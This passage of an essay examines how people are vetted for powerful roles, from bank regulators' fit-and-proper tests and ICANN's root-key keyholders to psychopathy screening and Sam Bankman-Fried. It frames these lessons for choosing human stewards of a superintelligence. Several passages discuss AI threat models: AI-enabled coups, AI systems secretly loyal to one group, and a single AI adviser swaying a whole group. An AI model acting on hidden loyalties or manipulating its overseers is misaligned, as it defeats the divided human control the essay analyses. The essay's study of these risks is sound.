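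Adamson continued to stand by his decision, though he eventually conceded that, with hindsight, the FSA had got it wrong. He said regulators would now turn Flowers down on essentially the same information, because they would require a bank's chair to have financial experience.

### The ban

The FCA banned Flowers in March 2018 for lack of integrity, not for his ignorance of banking. In 2011 he had used his work phone to call a premium-rate chat line nine times. The bank gave him a formal warning, but he later used his work email to send sexually explicit messages and to discuss buying and taking illegal drugs. He had broken the directors' code of conduct, which by his own account he had been "signally involved" in writing. In 2014 a court fined him £400 for possessing drugs.

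The misconduct in the FCA's case began more than a year after his meeting with the FSA, so even a perfect search of his records in 2010 would not have found it. The misconduct also did not cause the bank's losses. The regulator responsible for banks' financial safety separately barred two of the bank's senior executives, Barry Tootell and Keith Alderson. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulator Bans Two Former Co-operative Bank Senior Managers*, the regulator found that they had failed to use due skill, care and diligence. All three men failed the same test, but the executives' failings were much more closely connected with running a bank.

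### Holding named people responsible

The Treasury Committee called the old approval system a "narrow box-ticking exercise" that provided very little oversight of people once they were in their jobs. Adamson confirmed that the FSA had not formally supervised individuals.

In 2016 the Senior Managers Regime replaced the old system for banks. Senior managers now take personal responsibility for named duties, and firms have to recertify people every year. This is partly meant to make the initial approval matter less. If something goes wrong, the regulator can see whose job it was to prevent it, which gives managers a good reason to be careful.

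Yearly recertification is useful only if firms are willing to fail their own people. The Co-operative Bank caught Flowers misusing his phone in July 2011 and kept him as chair for almost two more years. Adamson said that nobody at the Co-op told the regulator about behaviour that might affect Flowers's role. A duty to recertify him would have forced someone to consider whether he was still fit to be chair, but the decision would have been made by colleagues who had already chosen to keep him.

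### Jes Staley and the letter

The regulator's case against Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015, was about a single letter. Staley had been friends for years with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. In October 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter, which Staley had approved, saying that the two men were not close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank.

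The FCA then obtained hundreds of emails. In them, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two men had also been in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

When the FCA decided to ban Staley from senior posts in finance, he denied that the letter was misleading and took the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that can review the regulator's decisions. The tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) reports that the tribunal found Staley knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it. The judge said that he had "acted without integrity", according to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025). The tribunal reduced his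 fine from the £1.8 million the FCA had proposed to £1.1 million because Barclays had since withheld shares he might have received.

The tribunal reached this conclusion by comparing two statements with the emails and considering what Staley knew and why he might have wanted to mislead the FCA. It did not need a general theory of integrity. The Atomic Energy Commission also relied on an old lie when it rejected Oppenheimer, but it used the lie to judge whether he could be trusted with secrets in future. Staley's ban also involves a forecast that he might mislead a regulator again, but the finding that he misled one in 2019 would be correct even if he never did so again.

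Judging people afterwards has drawbacks. The tribunal ruled almost six years after the letter, and the case depended on emails that Staley had no reason to think the FCA would see. A more careful liar might have left no such record. The FCA also banned Kasim Garipoglu, the owner of an online trading firm, for misconduct from 2012 to 2022, including while he was the firm's chief executive and had FCA approval.

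An earlier warning about Staley came in 2018, when regulators fined him £642,430 for his response to a whistleblower's letter. He stayed on as chief executive. Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles* (2025) notes that the tribunal would have expected that experience to make him especially careful about the wording of the 2019 letter.

Fit-and-proper approval needs a regulator that can demand documents and dismiss directors. Nobody would have that power over Harms's five stewards once they controlled a superintelligence.

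### Why regulators hardly ever refuse anyone

Regulators seldom have to refuse a candidate formally. Adamson explained that if the FSA had doubts after an application or first interview, it called the candidate to a second interview, where it could refuse them. Virtually all the candidates it was inclined to refuse withdrew instead. About one in ten applicants for senior posts across the financial industry withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and about one in five over the next three years. Adamson took the increase as a sign that the process had become tougher.

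The ECB sees the same behaviour on a smaller scale. Its largest banks submitted 1,672 candidates in 2025, and the ECB reports that banks withdrew 30 applications, just under 2 per cent, after it raised serious concerns. It had some concern in about 41 per cent of its assessments, most often about the candidate's available time, experience or conflicts of interest. But only about 9 per cent of its decisions came with a condition, an obligation or a recommendation, for example to fill a gap in a director's experience. In most of the other cases that raised concerns, the bank had presumably settled the concern or the ECB had decided it was minor.

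These figures can't show how accurate the test is, for the same reason that removals from the nuclear programme couldn't. The ECB's low refusal rate might only mean that banks have learned which candidates not to propose. Quiet withdrawals spare candidates a public refusal, but they also prevent outsiders from examining the reasons.

In some EU countries, supervisors have assessed directors only after they started work. PwC Legal reports that, under new EU rules, large banks in those countries must apply at least 30 working days before a new executive or chair takes up the post. That is about six weeks, but ECB assessments took an average of 113 days in 2025, so some people may still start before the ECB has decided.

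### Do the tests predict anything?

*The importance of the SSM's fitness and propriety work for banks' performance* (Van Breemen, Faella and colleagues, 2025) compares the ECB's assessments of 15,537 people appointed to bank boards between 2014 and 2023 with the banks' later performance. Banks whose appointees had raised concerns went on to earn lower profits relative to their assets. The link came mainly from concerns about experience and conflicts of interest, and it disappeared for mild concerns once the researchers separated these from severe ones. They conclude that supervisors seem to be good at spotting which appointees matter for a bank's performance.

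This is some evidence that the assessments contain useful information, but not sound evidence that they identify dishonest or dangerous people. Profit is a poor measure of integrity, since a reckless bank can be very profitable until it fails. A struggling bank may also find it harder to attract good directors, so its weakness could explain both the concerns and the low profits. And the study can't show how the candidates who withdrew would have performed.

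Its most surprising result is that banks tended to have lower profits when supervisors responded to concerns about an appointee with a non-binding recommendation, but not when they imposed a legally binding requirement. Van Breemen and colleagues think that banks may fix a problem quickly when a supervisor forces them to. If so, a regulator could sometimes do more good by attaching conditions to an appointment than by trying to predict how the appointee will perform. But supervisors can impose binding requirements only where the law allows it, so the two groups may also have differed in country or period.

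## The keyholders of the internet's address system

Bank regulators approve directors and punish those who later misbehave. The organisation that guards the most important key in the internet's address system also vets people, but it relies mainly on divided control, which means that no one can use the key without the agreement of others.

### What the root key protects

When someone types a web address, their computer uses a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the number of the machine that holds the site. Servers at the top, called the root, point to the servers for endings such as .com or .uk, and those point to the servers for individual names.

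Engineers designed the DNS without strong security. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an attacker who forges a reply can send people to a fake website or redirect their email. Since 2010 the root has used DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets software check that a reply is genuine. Each level of the directory confirms the key used by the level below, so the checks form a chain that starts with a single key at the root.

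ICANN, a non-profit organisation, manages this root key through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which still uses the older name IANA for much of its work. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), PTI uses the root key to sign a key held by Verisign, an American company, and Verisign uses that key to sign the contents of the root. Nobody who helps control one of these keys may help control the other.

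A thief with the root key could make forged replies look genuine to software that checks DNSSEC signatures. The thief would still have to get those replies to the victims, and couldn't use the key to read messages or switch off the internet. Many websites don't use DNSSEC, and the encryption in web browsers gives some separate protection.

### Why outsiders take part

When ICANN set up the system, it worked under contract to the US government, and people in other countries could reasonably have distrusted a key that only Americans controlled. ICANN's *Trusted Community Representatives* (2010) proposed inviting recognised members of the DNS technical community to help generate, back up and use the key, in order to improve "confidence and acceptance" of DNSSEC.

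*Launch TCR Selection* describes ICANN's plan to choose 21 trusted community representatives from people who submitted statements of interest. The plan excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce, which then oversaw the root. Fourteen representatives became cryptographic officers, who help operate the root key at two sites, one in the eastern United States and one in the west. The other seven became recovery key share holders, who would help restore the key from a backup after a disaster.

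The representatives also act as witnesses. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) explains that they attest afterwards that staff used the key properly.

### How they are chosen and replaced

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for people of "integrity, objectivity, and intelligence", with open minds and a reputation for sound judgement. They must understand the DNS, although strong technical knowledge is not the main consideration, and they must speak and write English. They serve as volunteers but can claim travel costs and a stipend. Nobody from an organisation affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign is eligible.

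These qualities are close to what Harms wants in his stewards, but IANA describes no test for them. Its staff compare the candidates' statements with the criteria, and a contractor then checks the backgrounds of those they prefer. Selectors keep their discussions of candidates confidential.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires checks of criminal history, references and finances at least every five years. Staff must consider rejecting anyone with a conviction for violence, drug dealing or computer crime at any time, or for financial crime, perjury or tax fraud in the past five years. The same applies to anyone who has a recent pattern of unpaid debts or fails to disclose any of these things. Each representative signs a declaration that they have not been investigated for fraud, theft or similar dishonesty in the past fifteen years.

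National laws limit what investigators can look up. Where a check falls short, IANA may ask for more references, so two representatives from different countries may have passed quite different checks. This is a drawback of IANA's deliberate choice to recruit from all over the world. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current keyholders under 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The 12 backups are less varied, with five from the United States and three from the Netherlands.

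ICANN originally intended the representatives to serve one-year terms, according to *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management* (Lamb, 2010), a presentation to a meeting of network engineers. Four of the people chosen in 2010 still hold their posts. IANA can now make cryptographic officers retire after five years, but it replaces at most one for long service at each regular ceremony, so that experienced people can train new ones. Recovery key share holders have no term limit. Long service gives an attacker more time to befriend or threaten keyholders, whose names IANA publishes.

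### A key ceremony

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the representatives and staff usually meet four times a year to use the root key. The key is stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs internally and never releases the key unencrypted. ICANN films each ceremony, and staff follow a published script.

An administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers then open the safes that hold the module and a set of deposit boxes. At least three of the site's seven cryptographic officers unlock their boxes with their own physical keys and take out smart cards, which go into the module one at a time. Once the module is active, staff use it to sign the keys that Verisign will need for the next three months. The process requires at least seven people in four roles.

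IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN at 11223344 for every card, so security does not depend on keeping the PIN secret. The protection comes from the locked boxes, the people who must be present and the recording.

Restoring the key from a backup requires five of the seven recovery key share holders and staff who can reach the encrypted copy. The thresholds of three and five out of seven are the same as in the original rules, set out in *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (Ljunggren et al., 2010).

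### Stuck locks and a change of key

No keyholder is publicly known to have tried to misuse the root key. This is weak evidence of their honesty, because a keyholder with dishonest intent could do little alone and might never have shown it. The known problems have been practical. In February 2020, for example, a ceremony took place four days late because staff couldn't open a safe and had to have it drilled.

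Two months later the pandemic stopped the representatives from travelling. For the next ceremony, cryptographic officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff and watched by video. To avoid repeating this every quarter, staff signed nine months' worth of Verisign's keys at once. The officers could still have reported misconduct, but could no longer have prevented it by refusing to open their boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020) permits exceptions to the usual controls after a disaster if management agrees and documents them. Divided control was therefore weaker in an emergency, when someone planning to seize power might prefer to act.

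Changing the root key is more likely to disrupt the internet than using it, because signature-checking software that doesn't have the new key will reject genuine addresses. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it until 2018 after receiving confusing data about which systems had the new key.

The second change was on 11 October 2026, 21 months after ICANN first published the new key. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, mentions mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system and an Asus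 router that recognised only the old key. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

In its rules, PTI assumes that 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. On that assumption, it puts the chance of a dishonest group large enough to misuse the key at less than one in a million.

The cryptographic officers provide only part of this protection. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, there is about a 1 in 270 chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest. But plotters would also need a dishonest person in each of the staff roles. In 2010 a site had four administrators, four internal witnesses and two pairs of safe controllers. Including them brings the chance down to about 1.2 in a million, close to the official figure. If 10 per cent of people were dishonest, the chance would be about 110 in a million, roughly 90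 times as high.

The calculation multiplies the chances, which is correct only if each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. That assumption is weakest for the staff, because the same organisation hires them all and could pressure them all. The representatives come from separate organisations, so their honesty is more likely to be independent.

The same method applies to any group of stewards. Suppose that each of seven people independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and that any three can act together. The chance that none is corrupt is 0.9 to the power of seven, or 47.8 per cent. The chance of exactly one is 37.2 per cent, and of exactly two 12.4 per cent. These add up to 97.4 per cent, which leaves about 2.6 per cent for three or more. If each person's chance is 20 per cent, the chance of three or more is about 15 per cent.

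Corrupt members can also do harm by refusing to act. In a group of five who must all agree, one corrupt member can block every decision. The chance that all five are corrupt is only 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 41 per cent.

| People who must agree | Corrupt members can act alone (10% corrupt) | Corrupt members can block (10% corrupt) | Corrupt members can act alone (20% corrupt) | Corrupt members can block (20% corrupt) |
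|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.03% | 67% |

The best threshold depends on whether a wrong action or a failure to act would be worse. IANA can accept a low threshold for routine signing because staff and cameras also guard the key. It can also accept some delay, because Verisign normally still has at least 33 days of signatures if a ceremony fails. Stewards who had to stop a dangerous AI within an hour would need a threshold low enough that no single member could block them.

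### When one flaw affects everyone

These figures are far too low if the same selector chose everyone. Suppose one selector in ten is corrupt or a very bad judge of people, and 80 per cent of the people such a selector picks are corrupt, compared with 2 per cent for other selectors. Any one steward still has about a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. But the chance that at least three of seven are corrupt rises from 2.6 per cent to about 10 per cent, and the chance that all five members of a group are corrupt rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30.

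A manipulator who can reach the whole group causes a similar problem. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an adviser has found an argument that would fool every member, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the group will agree to something it shouldn't. Adding members doesn't help, because the same argument works on them too. A group that takes all its advice from one AI would face this risk. The cheating at Malmstrom showed that shared pressure can have the same effect on people who mean no harm.

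Having several independent selectors choose the stewards would reduce the first problem. IANA's representatives come from many countries and employers, but IANA ultimately chooses them all, and both sites are in the United States. To address the second problem, members of a group would need separate advisers and sources of information, and would have to keep them after starting work together.

### Dividing power or finding good people

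Some researchers think the division of power matters more than the character of the people who hold it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, points out that people trying to seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. AI systems able to do those people's work would remove that check. The danger is greatest if the systems obey one leader, if someone has secretly made them loyal to a particular person or group, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

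They mostly propose rules and shared access. Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and outside experts should examine those systems for hidden loyalties. Several institutions should have access to powerful systems so that they can check each other. None of this requires anyone to recognise a virtuous leader. A corrigible AI of the kind Harms wants would obey its principal even in a coup, so his five stewards could not count on it to refuse.

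The arithmetic lends this argument considerable support. If 10 per cent of candidates are corrupt, requiring five of seven to agree reduces the chance of a corrupt action to about 1 in 5,700. To match that with a single steward, a selection method would have to be so reliable that only one appointee in 5,700 was corrupt, and no known test of character is nearly that accurate. Dividing power also gives some protection against people who become corrupt after appointment, whom entry tests can't detect.

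Vetting is worth more when control is divided. Halving the share of corrupt candidates from 20 to 10 per cent halves the risk from a single steward, but if five of seven stewards must act together, it cuts the risk of a corrupt action by a factor of about 26. IANA's personnel policy similarly warns that careless vetting would jeopardise control by several people. Somebody also has to set up the division and keep it in place. The people who share power may agree to concentrate it, for example if they trust one colleague or fear a common enemy.

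### Why the comparison only goes so far

A cryptographic officer helps carry out a script and doesn't decide which addresses the root contains. Anyone in the room can notice a departure from the script, and outsiders can later watch the recording and check the signatures with the public half of the key. This lets a selector choose ordinary, careful people and rely on others to catch their mistakes.

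Mistakes with the root key are also mostly reversible. IANA can publish an emergency replacement within 48 hours, although software that updates automatically waits at least 30 days before trusting a new key. The stewards of a superintelligence, by contrast, might make a decision that nobody could undo.

Stewards would also have to make open-ended decisions, such as which risks an AI should remove and what it may do to people who object. The right answers could not be scripted, and an observer could watch the whole meeting without knowing whether the stewards had chosen well. Unlike seven honest cryptographic officers, who will agree on whether staff followed the script, seven honest stewards might disagree about almost everything or agree on a terrible mistake, and a threshold would not protect anyone from that.

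Some of a steward's tasks resemble a key ceremony. Several people could hold the credentials needed to copy an AI's weights or to restart it after a shutdown, and a written rule could state when they may use them. A company could introduce this control now, without first finding someone wise enough to direct a superintelligence.

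## Tests of character: harmful traits, concern for humanity and the effect of power

Dividing control among several people works much better when few of them are corrupt, so selectors still need to assess candidates' character. Clearance offices, laboratories and bank regulators mostly rely on records, references and interviews. Psychologists have tried to measure character more directly, and some researchers want to use these measures to keep dangerous people out of power.

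### Screening leaders for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed screening heads of government, chief executives and other powerful people for malevolence. They define malevolence as strongly raised levels of some or all of four traits: psychopathy (little empathy or guilt, often with impulsiveness), narcissism (inflated self-importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering). Mild forms of these traits are common and don't count as malevolence.

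Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A ruler like them who had advanced AI might do even more harm and never lose power. They concede that extremist ideologies have probably mattered more in history than the personalities of individuals, and that people may notice cruelty mainly in leaders who did great damage. But they doubt that ordinary observers recognise malevolence in time. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and President Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements.

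The standard clinical test for psychopathy would be a poor screen for rulers. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items, such as lying, lack of remorse and juvenile delinquency, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually treat 30 or more as psychopathy. Some items concern coldness and manipulation, and others impulsiveness and an unruly life. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are cold and manipulative without being impulsive, because self-control keeps them out of prison and away from psychiatrists.

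Althaus and Baumann therefore call for measures that a clever candidate can't manipulate. Selectors could question former colleagues or hire private investigators, but a candidate may have charmed, bribed or frightened the people who know them. Some tests infer personality from how someone performs a task, without revealing the trait being measured, but the few that Althaus and Baumann found seemed to have low validity. Brain scans might one day show whether a person feels distress or pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. To develop such a scan, researchers would need to compare malevolent people with others. The obvious malevolent people to study are diagnosed psychopaths, but they may differ from those who escape diagnosis.

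A trusted test would give a result that everyone knew and could act on together, which is harder to do with private suspicions. Many people suspected that Stalin was malevolent, but his supporters could dismiss an accusation as slander, and the accuser risked reprisals.

That would also give people a reason to corrupt the test. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them. Althaus and Baumann also accept that any imperfect test will label some decent people malevolent, and that it may be unfair to reject people for traits they can't change. Such a label would probably be harder to live down than a refused clearance, which officially isn't a judgement of character.

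### Is a test that nobody can game within reach?

In 2024 a contributor to an online forum on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, was more hopeful. The contributor argued that early progress might be easy because few people were working on the problem. Employers and governments already accepted clearances, reference checks and even polygraphs, and companies that screen job applicants could make money from a good test. Charities linked to the movement could try it first, and AI companies and political parties might follow. The contributor thought even a noisy screen would probably be better than none.

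A psychologist who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject replied that personality researchers had been trying to prevent faking for years and that little easy progress was left. The psychologist had at first been hopeful about behavioural tasks and the analysis of free writing, but became much more pessimistic. Measures that are harder to game tend to be much noisier, so a questionnaire that people can fake may still predict an individual's behaviour better than a task they can't fake.

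Another contributor, Clare_Diane, considered questionnaires worse than useless for screening but thought that several physical measures might work in combination, if their errors were unrelated. One possible measure is pupil size. Most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something distressing, and the muscles responsible are not under direct conscious control. In a study of men in secure psychiatric hospitals in Britain, unpleasant images widened the pupils less in 25 men who scored high on the cold, manipulative side of psychopathy than in 27 who scored low. Clare_Diane calls this study too small to be useful on its own. It also compared two extreme groups, and a test that separates them could easily fail among ambitious, self-controlled politicians.

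Some police forces use a simpler method. Someone posing as a member of the public hands an officer a lost wallet full of cash, and investigators watch what the officer does with it. This measures conduct directly, and an officer who doesn't know about the test can't prepare for it. But investigators can only stage small temptations, and passing one is poor evidence of how someone would act with power over a country.

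### What integrity tests and interviews predict

Employers have used integrity tests for decades. Some use direct questions about theft, while others use questions about traits such as self-discipline and leave applicants to guess the purpose. Sackett and colleagues give these tests a validity of .31 for overall job performance. An earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) is more relevant to misconduct.

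In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity test scores correlated .32 with misconduct at work. The figure was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only .15 when the information came from records or other people. Someone who lies on the test may also lie about their later conduct, which would make .42 too high. Records miss much misconduct, so .15 may be too low. They also found that the tests' validity for job performance was .27 in studies by the tests' publishers and .12 in other studies.

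Suppose 5 per cent of applicants would commit serious misconduct and an employer rejects the tenth who score lowest on a test. If the test has a validity of .15, and assuming bell curves, the employer would keep out about one wrongdoer in six. Eleven of every twelve rejected applicants would have behaved well. Such a test might be worthwhile for a shop that hires hundreds of people a year, but somebody choosing five stewards would learn very little from it.

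Structured interviews do better. According to SIOP, the American society of organisational psychologists, they may be the best predictor of job performance, ahead of tests of mental ability. Interviewers often ask what candidates did in a particular kind of situation and score the answers on a fixed scale. A selector could ask candidates how they had treated someone who depended on them, and then check the story with that person. But the evidence for these interviews is also about job performance, and a ruthless person can be very good at many jobs.

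### How much applicants fake

People describe themselves more favourably on personality tests when they are applying for a job. In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined 33 studies and found that applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher than other people on conscientiousness and emotional stability, which puts the average applicant above about two-thirds of non-applicants. A pass mark that failed 10 per cent of non-applicants would fail only about 4 per cent of applicants.

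Some people exaggerate much more than others and rise towards the top of the list, where someone choosing a few stewards would look. If everyone exaggerated equally, their ranking would stay the same and selectors could correct for it by raising the threshold.

Other evidence suggests faking is a smaller problem. In 2007 Joyce Hogan and colleagues studied more than 5,000 people who had been turned down for a job, applied again six months later and took the same personality test. They had good reason to change their answers, yet only about one in twenty improved noticeably on any scale. However, they were applicants both times, so they may have been exaggerating from the start. They also may not have known which answers had counted against them.

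Candidates fake in interviews too. Julia Levashina and Michael Campion found that more than 90 per cent of student job-seekers admitted to doing so. Most of this faking was mild, such as playing up a strength, but between 28 and 75 per cent admitted to forms closer to lying.

Some questionnaires make applicants choose between equally flattering statements, such as "I work hard" and "I am easy to get on with". This seems to reduce faking considerably. The method would be difficult to use for cruelty, because hardly any statement that reveals cruelty is as flattering as the alternative.

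### How common harmful traits are

Harmful traits are much more common than spying, which makes screening for them more promising in one respect. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopaths. Studies that used the clinical checklist gave only 1.2 per cent. The estimate for people in certain organisations, including managers and executives, was 12.9 per cent, but it came from three studies with 668 people, and the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 25 per cent.

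For one of those three samples, the psychologist Katarina Fritzon and colleagues studied 261 purchasing and supply professionals. This sample is probably the source of a widely repeated claim that one executive in five is a psychopath. Retraction Watch (2018) reports that Fritzon and a graduate student suggested this figure in a paper that a journal retracted for paraphrasing somebody else's dissertation. The retraction doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but one group of supply professionals can't represent executives in general.

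There is even less support for the claim that one in ten people on Wall Street is a psychopath. According to Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*, the claim traces back to Robert Hare, the psychologist who devised the checklist, but he said his sample of corporate professionals didn't represent Wall Street.

He was apparently referring to the sample in *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which consisted of 203 managers and other professionals whom seven American companies had picked for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more, while four in five scored between 0 and 3. On a rough conversion to a shorter checklist, 3 per cent of the group reached the equivalent level, compared with 0.2 per cent of a sample from the general community. That is fifteen times the rate, but the comparison depends on a handful of people, and one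 consultant scored everybody in the corporate sample.

Colleagues and bosses tended to rate the high scorers as good communicators but poor team players. The high scorers also had worse performance reviews, yet several were directors or vice presidents. So the people around them had noticed problems that the companies' promotion decisions hadn't taken into account. This gives some support to Althaus and Baumann's suggestion of asking colleagues. The link between the scores and the ratings is probably weaker than it looks, because the consultant had talked to colleagues before giving the scores.

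Larger reviews give a less dramatic picture. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Karen Landay and a co-author report that people with psychopathic tendencies are slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Marcus Credé, who worked with them on the meta-analysis behind the article, told Iowa State University (2018) that they had found "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

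Estimates of how common narcissism is depend heavily on the definition. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring harmful traits, compares two ways of counting narcissistic personality disorder in the same survey of 43,093 Americans. The rate was 6.2 per cent when at least one symptom had to cause problems in a person's life, and 1.0 per cent when every symptom that counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or problems. Neither count includes narcissists who are content and successful, and selectors should worry about them most.

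The essay also reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of harmful traits. In a separate international survey, almost 17 per cent of more than 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Some of them may have been joking or thinking of a particular enemy, but some who did not agree may have hidden similar feelings.

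The table applies three of these base rates to an imaginary test that catches 80 per cent of people with a harmful trait and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the others. The National Research Council assumed the same accuracy for its hypothetical polygraph.

| Share with the trait before the test | Chance that a flagged person has it | Share with the trait among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 6% | 0.3% |
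| 4.5% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 12.9% | 43% | 3.4% |

Even at the highest rate, most of the people flagged would not have the trait, so publishing the results would be cruel. But the share of harmful people among those who passed would be about a quarter of the share among all candidates, and a selector with plenty of good candidates could accept the false positives. No existing test is known to be this accurate when candidates have a reason to cheat.

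A person can also do enormous damage without reaching the threshold. In ordinary jobs, harmful traits predict trouble only moderately well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples and found that these traits were associated with more misconduct at work but explained little of the variation in job performance.

WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (2022) describes a study that applied the clinical checklist to six chief executives known for their part in huge corporate scandals, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. All six scored above average but below the threshold for psychopathy, so a screen based on that threshold would have passed them all. The researchers knew about the scandals, which if anything should have raised the scores. They found Machiavellian tendencies in all six but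 also blamed the companies, which had weak oversight, bad incentives and strong pressure to conform.

### Measuring concern for all humanity

Someone can be free of harmful traits and still care only about their family or nation. Harms wants stewards with a deep love for humanity. Psychologists measure something close to this with the Identification With All Humanity scale, a questionnaire that Sam McFarland and colleagues published in 2012. People answer each of its nine questions separately about their community, their country and all humans everywhere. They rate, for example, how close they feel to each group, how often they think of it as "we", and how much it upsets them when bad things happen to its members. Researchers often adjust the answers about humanity for the answers about community and country, since some people say they feel close to everybody.

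McFarland and colleagues found that high scorers knew more about global humanitarian problems, were more willing to give to international relief, and valued the lives of foreigners and compatriots more equally. Members of the campaign group Human Rights Watch scored especially high, so the scale can identify people who have already acted on such concern.

Nancy Buchan and colleagues found similar results in an experiment with a shorter questionnaire. They asked more than a thousand people in six countries to divide real money between themselves, a local group and a worldwide group. People who identified more strongly with the world gave more to the worldwide group, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person expected others to give.

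These acts required little sacrifice, and nobody in the studies gained power by scoring high. A candidate for stewardship could easily tell which answers the selector wanted. Sincere answers can also mislead. *What is malevolence?* describes communal narcissists, who feed their need for admiration by seeing themselves as exceptionally caring. Such a person could score very high without consciously lying. The essay also describes how Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for the communist cause, so devotion to a better world can exist alongside great cruelty.

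### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried convinced many well-informed people that he cared about humanity. He said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away, and in 2019 he co-founded FTX, which became one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2022 his charitable fund committed more than $100 million, partly to projects meant to reduce the risk of disasters from AI and pandemics. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money for charity, and later advised the fund. The investment firm Sequoia put more than $200 million into FTX.

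FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it could not return about $8 billion of its customers' money. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some of the apparent evidence of his character was for show. He was known for driving a Toyota Corolla, and Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he thought it was better for his image than a luxury car. His donations did go to real charities, but it is unclear how much of the money was his to give.

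Nobody else can know how much of Sam Bankman-Fried's concern for humanity was genuine. After FTX collapsed, he wrote to the journalist Kelsey Piper about a "dumb game" in which people say the right things to be liked by everyone. He later said he had been referring to how companies manage their image, and that his charitable aims were real.

If Sam Bankman-Fried did care about humanity, his ideas about how to help it were alarming. Caroline Ellison testified that he saw no place in his moral theory for rules against lying or stealing. She also said he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

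He had said something similar in public eight months before the collapse. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would repeatedly play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. He said he would, with some caveats. The chance of surviving ten rounds is about 1 in 840. That answer should rule out a steward, however sincere he is, but a selector who asked only how much he cared about humanity would never have heard it.

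Former colleagues had useful evidence too. In 2018 about half the staff of his trading firm left after a dispute with him. TIME later reported that some of them had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement that he was reckless and untrustworthy. Those leaders may have found it hard to tell a serious warning from bitterness over the dispute. Still, a thorough reference check would have reached these people years before FTX failed.

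MacAskill said afterwards that he placed "even more weight" than before on governance, meaning oversight, feedback and incentives. Clare_Diane agrees that these matter but objects to treating them as a substitute for judging character, and notes that some people were reluctant to describe Bankman-Fried's personality even after the trial. Either approach might have helped. FTX had very little independent oversight, and a competent auditor with full access could have found that customers' money was missing without assessing Bankman-Fried's character.

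### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

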